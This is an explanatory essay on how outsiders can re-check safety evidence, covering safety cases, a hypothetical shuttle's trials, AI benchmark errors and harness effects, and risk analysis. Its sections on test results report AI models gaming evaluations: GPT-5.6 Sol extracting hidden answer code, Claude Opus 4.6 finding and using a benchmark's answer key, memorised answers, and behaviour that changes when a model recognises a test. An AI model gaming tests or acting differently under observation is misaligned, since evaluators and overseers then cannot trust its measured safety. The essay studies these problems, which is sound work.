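# Safety evidence that outsiders can review: test results, analyses and operational records

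## What counts as safety evidence, and what does it mean to review it independently?

Developers and operators of dangerous systems have to give reasons for believing that those systems are safe enough to use. Safety evidence consists of the test results, engineering analyses, expert judgements and operating records they cite. Such evidence is provided for railway signalling, nuclear plants, aircraft software and, in the last few years, the most capable AI models. Much of it comes from the people who built or run the system, who know it best but also gain the most from a favourable verdict. That is why there is demand for outside reviewers, meaning individuals or organisations that did not produce the evidence and do not answer to those who did.

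Safety evidence is usually presented in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, links the spread of safety cases to disasters such as the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. Both industries had safety standards at the time, but in Kelly's account, the designers and operators had not shown that they had thought about safety systematically. Operators had previously satisfied a regulator's list of requirements, but the standards that followed required them to make their own safety argument.

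The stated use is part of that argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote, ties a safety case to a given application in a given environment. Kelly gives the example of a house brick, which nobody could argue is safe without knowing its intended use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about safety that evidence has to support. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives a short example, "The train is safe". Evidence establishes facts relevant to the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. Few broad claims can rest directly on a document, so authors break them down into narrower ones. In one of Kelly's examples, the top claim is that the control logic of a press contains no faults. A much narrower claim below it is that the press can close unintentionally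 after its point of no return only if a component fails. An engineer can support this narrower claim with a fault analysis and the results of tests aimed at the hazard.

Safety cases for AI take the same form. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) splits the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" into two: that the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. It also estimates that, in a fragment with only seven components, 95% confidence in the overall claim requires 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components are independent and all necessary. If that is roughly right, a reviewer cannot accept a supporting item without checking it just because the argument above it looks sound.

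The argument can also be missing. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, describes a common failing in which hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables come with little explanation of what they support, so the reader has to guess. He adds that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without having an actual safety case.

The line between argument and evidence is less clear than the definitions suggest. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, point out that further argument could replace any item of evidence, and that theories of informal argument give no clear guidance on when to stop. Sun and Kelly (2012), in *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases*, separate source data from the assertions an author draws from it. This distinction may be more practical for a reviewer. A braking trace and the sentence "the vehicle stopped in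 time" can appear on the same page, but only the trace is a raw record, meaning one that an instrument or a person captured at the time, before anyone summarised it.

### Four types of evidence

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed route through a town, and claims that the shuttle stops for pedestrians who step into its path. The company has several familiar kinds of evidence. It has driven the shuttle at dummy pedestrians on a closed track and recorded whether it stopped. Its safety engineers have drawn a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event (the shuttle fails to stop) and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. One of its software engineers has read the braking code and judged it sound. The company also has six months of driving logs from the route.

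*A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) sorts evidence about software into the same four types. Testing covers anything that comes from executing the software. Analysis is the repeatable and objective examination of an artefact, such as a design or code, and includes mathematical proof. Review is subjective manual assessment. Field experience comes from operating a system.

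Hawkins and Kelly distinguish analysis from review. Two people who carry out the same analysis should reach the same answer, while two people who review the same code may well reach different ones. The distinction is a little less sharp in their comparison of the types of evidence, where they concede that non-formal methods of analysis "may not be repeatable". For example, everyone should get the same result from the arithmetic on a finished fault tree, but someone first has to decide which failures to include.

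The four headings cover many types of evidence. *Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety*, by Nair, de la Vara and two co-authors, reviewed 171 papers and sorted the evidence in them into 49 types. *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification*, by Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2014), extended the review to 218 papers and still had 49 types. About a dozen are kinds of test result. Risk analyses and model checking fall under analysis, code inspections under review, and historical service data under field experience.

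Some of the 49 types of evidence fit none of the four categories. The glossary in Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2012), *SLR on Evidence Classification, Structuring and Assessment for Safety*, includes project plans, engineers' CVs and the minutes of safety meetings. A CV doesn't show that a shuttle stops, but it helps reviewers judge whether to trust the people who produced the evidence that does.

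Of the original 171 papers, 52% refer to risk analysis results and 2% to system testing results. These figures are a poor guide to what companies file, because they count academic papers, 70% of which reported no validation in real projects.

### Three questions to ask of any item

Safety standards often include long lists of suitable evidence. Hawkins and Kelly think such lists cannot establish whether the evidence is sufficient, because that depends on the claim. They propose asking instead whether this type of evidence can support the claim, whether this particular instance can support it, and whether anyone can trust the instance to provide the support expected of its type.

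The type of evidence is the first thing to ask about because each type has built-in limits. Tests show what happened in the cases somebody chose to run, and Hawkins and Kelly quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. An analysis depends on the accuracy of its model. A code review can find mistakes but cannot directly demonstrate that the shuttle stops. Field experience may not have exposed every relevant error and may come from a setting unlike the one in question.

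Evidence can be of the right type for a claim and still fail to support it. Hawkins and Kelly give the example of a code review done on the wrong version of the software. If the shuttle received new braking software after the engineer's review, the review covers software the shuttle no longer uses. They also say a reviewer should check the evidence's assumptions, coverage and level of detail. A failure analysis may assume a barrier between software components that nobody built. Tests of how components work together are at the wrong level of detail to support a claim about the structure of the code.

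Hawkins and Kelly judge whether evidence is trustworthy by looking at the process that generated it and asking how each input to that process could have gone wrong. They borrow prompt words from hazard analysis. Applied to the people who run a test, "less" suggests testers without enough competence, and "as well as" suggests developers who also did the testing. Applied to the test cases, "other than" suggests a case that defines the correct output wrongly, so the test passes even though the function is missing. In the shuttle's track trials, an example would be a plan that counts slowing down as stopping.

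Hawkins and Kelly mention encouraging results from case studies and plans for further validation, so the scheme is better seen as a sensible checklist than as a proven instrument. It also creates a need for evidence that the safety evidence can be trusted, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that "evidence about evidence could get horribly recursive". One way to stop the recursion is for an outsider to check the safety evidence directly.

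### Four depths of re-examination

The shallowest check is inspection, which means reading the evidence and the reasoning attached to it. The author only needs to provide documents that contain the reasoning and identify the version of the system. A reviewer can then catch a wrong version or a conclusion that does not follow, but will usually miss mistakes made before the document was written.

Recomputation means deriving the reported result again from the author's raw records. The reviewer needs those records and the rules the author used to turn them into a result, such as what counted as a stop and which runs to leave out. The reviewer also needs the records' provenance, which is the documented history of which system version made each record, when, and who has handled it since.

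Records of this kind do not always survive. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence, warns financial auditors that some electronic information may be irretrievable after a time, and that they may therefore have to ask a company to keep it. Nair and de la Vara describe a similar problem in safety work, where a supplier who does not know what evidence the assessor will want fails to record it and then has to reconstruct it at considerable expense.

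A rerun goes further by repeating the author's test or analysis with the same materials and method. Repeating the track trials requires the same model of shuttle with the same software, the dummies, the written procedure and all the settings. Because two runs of a physical test seldom agree exactly, it also requires a stated tolerance, set in advance, for how large a difference counts as disagreement.

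In an independent repetition, the reviewer answers the same question using their own materials and method. They need fewer of the author's documents, but they do need access to the system and the exact wording of the claim. They are also less likely to repeat the author's mistakes. If the author's trial plan counts slowing down as stopping, for example, rerunning it gives the same wrong answer, but a reviewer who designs new trials might avoid the error. If the results differ, though, nobody knows at first whether the author made a mistake or the two methods measured different things.

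Other fields have near equivalents with confusing names. Auditors speak of inspection, recalculation and reperformance. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards papers a "Results Reproduced" badge when a different team gets the same result with the same set-up, and a "Results Replicated" badge when the set-up differs as well. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the association swapped the two terms that year. Without further explanation, "reproducible" can therefore mean that another team can get the same result with the same set-up or with a different one.

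For the shuttle, the possibilities are roughly these, if the company hands over everything it has:

| Evidence | Inspection | Recomputation | Rerun | Independent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track trials | Yes | Yes, from the sensor recordings | Yes, with the same shuttle, software and dummies | Yes, with trials of the reviewer's design |
| Fault tree | Yes | Yes, from the tree and its failure data | Partly: a second team may draw a different tree | Yes, from the design documents |
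| Engineer's code review | Only as far as the engineer wrote reasons down | No | Partly: same code and checklist, another person's judgement | Yes, with access to the code |
| Six months of driving logs | Yes | Yes, from the raw logs | No: nobody can drive the same six months again | Only through new driving or separate records |

The code review differs from the other examples because there may be no record from which its conclusion follows. Asking the engineer is probably not enough to fill that gap. Under the IAASA standard for financial audits, inquiry alone is ordinarily insufficient to show that accounts are free of material misstatement, and it is hard to see why safety reviews should be more lenient.

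### Reviewability and strength

How deeply an outsider can check a piece of evidence is separate from how strongly it supports the claim. Auditors make a similar distinction between reliability and relevance, which IAASA illustrates with a company's debts to suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated these debts can test the ones recorded in its books. If the auditor suspects that the company has understated them, the same test is useless however carefully the auditor performs it, because the missing debts are not in the books. The auditor would need to check unpaid invoices and later payments instead.

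The track trials could have the same problem. Suppose they all took place in dry daylight with adult-sized dummies. Another team could rerun every one, match the stopping distances closely, and learn almost nothing about a child at dusk in the rain. Or suppose the dummy always stood where the shuttle halts anyway to pick up passengers. The results would agree with the claim even if the shuttle's sensors were dead. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), require evidence to distinguish a claim from its alternatives, including its negation.

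*Assuring Transformative Technologies* makes a related distinction between claims about "something measured" and claims about "something useful". Reviewers can confirm the first kind by recomputing results or rerunning tests. For example, they can confirm that the shuttle stopped for a dummy on a dry track. The claim that it will stop for people in the town is an inference, which they have to assess without a raw record to check it against.

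The code review has the opposite problem. The engineer read the code that decides whether to brake, so its relevance is hard to dispute, but the only record of the work may be a signature. Nair and de la Vara say that expert judgement is credible only when its rationale is explicit. Barrett and colleagues see the same difficulty for third parties assessing an AI developer's probability estimates, where the reasoning is subjective or hidden. The engineer may be right, but an outsider can only find out by reading the code again, which produces new evidence and leaves the original review unchecked.

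## What can an outsider re-check in a test result?

The shuttle company reports that its vehicle stopped for the dummy in 95% of 200 track trials. To check that figure, an outsider has to trace it back to the trials, because a different kind of mistake can enter at each step.

| Step | What the reviewer needs | Mistake that becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The software and hardware record for each trial | The company tested a version it no longer runs |
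| Test items | The list of scenarios | Scenarios that are faulty, too easy or near-copies of each other |
| Harness | The rig that moves the dummy, and the software that times and scores each trial | A rig that releases the dummy early and gives the shuttle extra time |
| Settings | Speeds, weather, sensor configuration | Conditions kinder than those on the route |
| Raw outputs | Video and sensor recordings | A stop that something other than the shuttle caused |
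| Scoring rule | The written definition of a stop | Slowing down counted as stopping |
| Exclusions | A log of every trial that began, with reasons for any omission | Failures left out of the total |

An AI system's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, goes through the same steps. The version is a particular copy of the model. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and marks the results. The settings include how long the model may reason. The raw outputs are transcripts, which are full records of each run's inputs, outputs, tool use and, if the tester kept it, the model's written reasoning.

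### How much 190 stops out of 200 can show

The shuttle stopped in 190 of 200 trials, or 95%. The standard error, which measures how much that percentage would vary by chance if the company repeated all 200 trials, is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 200, or about 1.5 percentage points. This formula assumes that the trials are independent.

The list of test items may show that the trials were not independent. Suppose the company had only 20 scenarios, ran each one ten times, and got the same outcome every time. The trials then contain only 20 separate pieces of information, and the standard error is about 4.9 points. All ten failures also come from a single scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. If the shuttle will run in a town with many parked vans, that repeated failure matters more than the average result.

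Repeated runs usually agree only in part, so the right figure tends to lie between these two. AI tests have the same problem because evaluators often run a model several times on each task. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and test contexts, which avoids treating every run as new information.

Next, the reviewer watches the video and finds that the safety driver braked in four of the 190 stops. The shuttle therefore stopped by itself in 186 of the 200 trials, or 93%. The company might prefer to drop those four trials, since nobody knows what the shuttle would have done alone, which would make the rate 186 out of 196, or 94.9%. Both calculations are correct, so the company should choose its rule for counting such trials before it sees the results, and a reviewer should ask when it chose the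 rule.

Even a record with no failures can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the shuttle's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 300 failure-free trials support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials, so a bound of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials.

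The bound depends heavily on the steps at the bottom of the table. One failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%, so a company that finds a reason to exclude that trial lowers the bound by more than a third. If the 300 trials were 30 scenarios, each run ten times with identical outcomes, the bound is nearly 10%.

### Faulty test items

Some of the largest errors that reviewers have found in AI tests were in the test items. SWE-bench is a benchmark of programming tasks, each built from a bug report in an open-source project and a programmer's fix. The model is given the report and the code and writes its own fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

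OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a re-examination of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team re-checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the model could not have known. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. For example, the tests for one task covered three faults, although its description covered only one.

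OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because they were hard, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those 82 had a fair solution, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models were working partly from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For at least some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. The score is the same whether a model remembers an answer or works it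 out, so transcripts were needed to tell the difference.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the advice. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by researchers reviewed these and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The true share may be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

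Some of these faults helped the models. Engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that checked too little, which lets an incomplete fix pass. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

OpenAI has a stake in the results, since its own models compete on both benchmarks and it put one of them together. But both sets of tasks are public, so others can repeat the work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, perhaps because it doesn't count tasks whose tests are too lenient. The writer reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

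FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had errors on a similar scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by June Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, and that 42% of the original set had errors. An outsider can confirm that percentage from the list of changes, since 147 of the 350 original problems is 42%. To confirm that a particular correction is right, an outsider would need the problem itself, and Epoch has published only twelve of the problems.

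Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a second-hand account on an agency's blog, reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. If so, the errors distorted estimates of how much each model can do more than they distorted comparisons between models. Safety claims often depend on those estimates. An item that wrongly rejects a correct answer makes a model look weaker, which helps a developer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

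### Publishing the items or keeping them secret

Open test items made the SWE-bench audits possible but also let the answers into training data. Because FrontierMath was kept secret, few models can have trained on its answers, but outsiders had no way to find its errors, which remained until Epoch ran its own review.

Epoch AI releases its prompt, its code and logs of models attempting the twelve public problems, so a reviewer can see how the test works, but the sample reveals much less about the rest of the problems. Even if Epoch had chosen the twelve at random and all of them were sound, the zero-failure calculation would only show that the error rate was below about 22%. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so one of the companies whose models take the test can read problems that outside reviewers cannot.

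OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test sets and adding canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that help developers filter test material out of their training data. Canary strings only work if developers do the filtering. OpenAI also recommends tasks that experts write privately, though it admits that these take a lot of resources. Reviewers would then need a way to see the private tasks without releasing them.

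### One model with two scores

The choice of harness can affect a score more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it selects. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories so that earlier work stays available.

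The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort, and 99.9% with OpenAI's features at "high", which is one or two notches lower. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, and at high they are 54.8% and 99.9%. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

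The second harness followed a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff puzzled by its low score examined its attempts at the games. The official harness was throwing away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

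According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard set-up without any provider's special settings so that the comparison is fair. A standard set-up is better for comparing models, while the developer's own is closer to what customers will use.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol. Astra's score came from the harness with OpenAI's features, and Sol's came from the standard one. TNW had itself published the comparison without mentioning this difference.

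For a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, the relevant harness is the one that gets the most out of the model, because an attacker will look for it too. Finding it is hard. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by AISI, the UK government's AI testing institute, lists better prompts, extra training and added tools as ways to draw out what a model can do, but acknowledges that the institute was still far from drawing out everything. It also warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they tune the set-up on the same tasks they later use to score it, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

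Rerunning a test can reveal faults in the harness that reading about it would miss. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it ran every model through the same set-up and, during its first large runs, found and fixed several problems in the testing framework. Such work takes time that outside evaluators don't always get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four working days with Astra before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 working days are often necessary.

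### Deciding what counts as a pass

The choice of how to treat the four stops by the shuttle's safety driver changed the shuttle's rate by two points at most, but a similar choice changed one AI result by a factor of more than 20.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

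METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, because an unnoticed cheat would count as a success under all three rules. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that the figure depends on which rule is used.

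When test answers are marked automatically, an outsider also needs to check the marking. AISI used AI models to grade open-ended answers against experts' marking guides, and calibrated these graders with scores from human experts. To repeat that calibration, a reviewer needs the answers, the marking guides and the human scores. AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, partly because of grading errors.

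### Systems that behave differently under test

If a system behaves differently when someone is testing it, the result can mislead even when every step from the score back to the raw records checks out. The shuttle would do this if, say, its braking software were more cautious wherever the map showed the test track. AI models can pick up on much subtler cues. An AI system's recognition that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness, and it may change what the system does.

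Vishwarupe and colleagues collect published examples. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that during a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, its model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of the questions that it was probably in a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

Anthropic researchers looked inside models and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test involving destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Models also sometimes say openly that they think they are being tested, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. These rates come from different tests and methods, so the gap between 26% and 9% doesn't measure how often a model notices a test without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*,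 a review posted online, cites one such case, in which Anthropic's Mythos model showed signs of awareness in its behaviour but none in its written reasoning. A reviewer who searches transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" will miss cases like that.

Recognising a test may change how a model behaves, but it doesn't have to. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models. The model took more covert actions when the researchers removed passages from its reasoning that showed awareness of being tested, and fewer when they inserted such passages. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on this work, describes the effect as clear but incomplete, possibly because removing the visible passages leaves some hidden awareness.

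Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble ordinary use. They prove that an average over both kinds of setting cannot reveal this difference. If an evaluator mixes the two settings equally, a model that behaves safely in every test but never in ordinary use scores 50%. A model that behaves safely half the time in both settings gets the same score, and more runs will not distinguish the two models.

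The proof is simple and shows only what an average can conceal, not that any real model is split like this. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting results for the two settings separately. But it is hard to build a setting that a model cannot tell from ordinary use, and the paper acknowledges that some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, exist only as tests. Most benchmark scores come only from test-like settings, so a reviewer usually has to guess the rate in ordinary use.

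If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, the effect on a test result depends on the claim it supports. A claim that the model can do something still holds, because the model did it at least once. A claim about how often the model does something in ordinary use becomes weaker, and a claim that bad behaviour stays under a limit may be false. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit for ordinary use is 10%. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, which is over the limit.

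*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey from the machine learning conference ICML, lists possible remedies. Evaluators can make tests more like deployment or try to suppress models' awareness of being tested, and developers can keep information about evaluations out of training data. The last remedy conflicts with publication, because the reports and transcripts that let outsiders review a test also show future models what tests look like.

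### Can a test show that something is absent?

Three hundred trials without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate in similar trials. But they provide little evidence about a system that has behaviour to conceal and can recognise the trials. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, on this point.

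Recent laws and guidelines on AI can be read as increasingly calling for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and shows no early signs of escaping human control. Behavioural tests record only what a model does. A model that hides an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart from the record, even with more tests of the same kind.

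Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, or for setting bounds on bias and on robustness to specified inputs. To show the absence of hidden objectives or deception, they also want evidence from inside the model, such as results from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers in that study had access to the model's internals, which outside reviewers rarely get.

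One of the five objections the paper records is that better behavioural tests, combined with a safety case, can give useful probabilities, as they do in aviation and medicine. The paper replies that failures in those fields are better understood, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the products operate, but nothing similar limits a frontier AI model. This reply seems right for hidden objectives but, as Seth and Sankarapu accept, it does not affect most ordinary test claims.

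Other critics consider the science of reading models' internals too immature. Seth and Sankarapu largely agree and give this as their reason for proposing a voluntary pilot instead of a legal requirement. They take more seriously the worry that internal evidence would be as unreliable as behavioural evidence but look more scientific, since a probe can give the same result every time without measuring what matters. They would therefore require three kinds of evidence to agree: the probe result, evidence of which internal components produce the safe behaviour, and evidence that those components emerged during safety training. Seth and Sankarapu say governments should ask developers to substantiate narrower claims if outsiders cannot reproduce this evidence.

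According to the paper, outside evaluators already have a fair amount of access, but mostly to models' behaviour, and a model's internals would be hard to interpret even for someone who could see all of them. This is the paper's reply to people who think the real obstacle is access.

The remaining objection comes from researchers who work on AI control, meaning safeguards intended to limit the harm a model can do whether or not it has bad objectives. They argue that nobody needs to prove that hidden objectives are absent. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits risk only while the safeguards hold, and that laws often require information about the model itself. The second point is about how laws are worded. A developer who could show that the safeguards hold might have an adequate safety case without claiming anything about hidden objectives.

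The paper's argument is strongest for a model that hides its objectives perfectly on every test. Current models don't seem able to do that. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, as saying there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by behavioural means alone.

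Sol's cheating somewhat reassured METR. The misbehaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testing before release has not traditionally included.

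## Can a second team reproduce a risk analysis?

Trials cannot measure very rare failures. To support a claim that the shuttle's brakes fail less than once in a million demands, the company would need about three million trials without a failure. In practice, it will calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts and a diagram of how they fit together. Another team might calculate a quite different rate for the same shuttle.

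### How engineers make a risk analysis

*ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) divides a full risk analysis of a chemical plant into four steps. Analysts find the parts of the plant that matter for safety, describe how accidents could develop there, estimate how often each accident would happen and how much harm it would do, and combine the results.

Hazard analysis is the search for possible accidents. In some methods, engineers take each part of the plant in turn and ask what would happen if it did nothing, did too little or acted late. Other methods start with a possible accident and work back to its causes, and others apply checklists drawn from past accidents to each area of the plant. Most teams combine several methods.

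The shuttle's fault tree works backwards from a failure to brake for a pedestrian to its possible causes. The shuttle fails to brake if the sensors miss the person, the software sends no command, or the brakes do not respond, so these three branches meet at an OR gate. Either of the shuttle's two braking channels can stop it alone, so the brakes fail only if both channels do, and those two failures meet at an AND gate. The probabilities of rare failures roughly add up at an OR gate, while those of independent failures multiply at an AND gate.

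An event tree works in the other direction, starting with an event such as a pedestrian stepping out and branching wherever the next thing could go right or wrong. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of the outcome at its end. In the probabilistic approach, risk is that frequency times the harm, summed over all accidents. Some European countries use a deterministic approach, which considers only the possible consequences.

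### Two braking channels

Suppose each braking channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on the same demand with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or once in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too, such as the loss of a shared power supply. The probability of a double failure is then

0.1 × 1/1,000 + (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 0.000101,

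or about one in 10,000. The first term is the shared cause. The second is coincidence, and it is more than 100 times smaller.

If the shuttle brakes for pedestrians 100 times a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a failure about once every 27 years, while a rate of one in 10,000 means one about every 100 days.

Even if only one channel failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, double failures are twice as frequent as calculated by assuming that the channels fail independently. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that the share is below one in 1,000, the company would need records of about 3,000 channel failures, none with a shared cause. The shuttle would take about 41 years to accumulate that many failures.

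A reviewer can't find out which figure is right by recomputing them, because the arithmetic is correct in both. If the company reports only "one in a million", the reviewer has nothing to question. If it also hands over the fault tree and states that it treated the channels as independent, the reviewer can ask for the wiring diagrams, the software in each channel and the maintenance schedule. The reviewer can then look for something the channels share, such as a single power supply, which would be reason enough to reject the figure.

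The rest of the analysis also mixes calculation and choice. A program can list every combination of failures in a finished fault tree and calculate the total probability, but an analyst chose where the system ends, which accidents to include, which failures to treat as independent and which failure rates to use. The rates often come from general databases or from field records of similar parts, which may have operated in milder conditions. A reader can see these choices only if the analyst wrote them down. To find out how much they affect the result, several teams have to analyse the same system separately.

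### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In the late 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had teams analyse the risks of the same ammonia storage facility. According to Markert and colleagues, the 11 teams' results differed greatly, and the organisers could not trace the sources of the differences in enough detail.

A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and aimed to find those sources. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe how seven teams analysed another ammonia store. The teams included a British regulator, a consultancy, a university and several research institutes. They all received the same documents, visited the site once and could question its staff. Each team first looked for hazards in its own way, and then all seven assessed the same 11 accidents. Six teams estimated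 numerical frequencies, while the seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident to happen.

The highest frequency the six estimated was 12 times the lowest for the accident they agreed on most, and about 25,000 times the lowest for the one they agreed on least.

The rupture of a ten-inch pipe shows how such differences arise. One team expected it once in 50 million years and another about once in 5,900 years, a ratio of 8,500. The first team counted 100 metres of pipe and the second counted 900, a factor of nine. The first assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year and the second assumed constant use, a factor of 438. The second team's failure rate per metre was also twice as high. Together, these three factors multiply to about 7,900, which explains nearly all of the difference.

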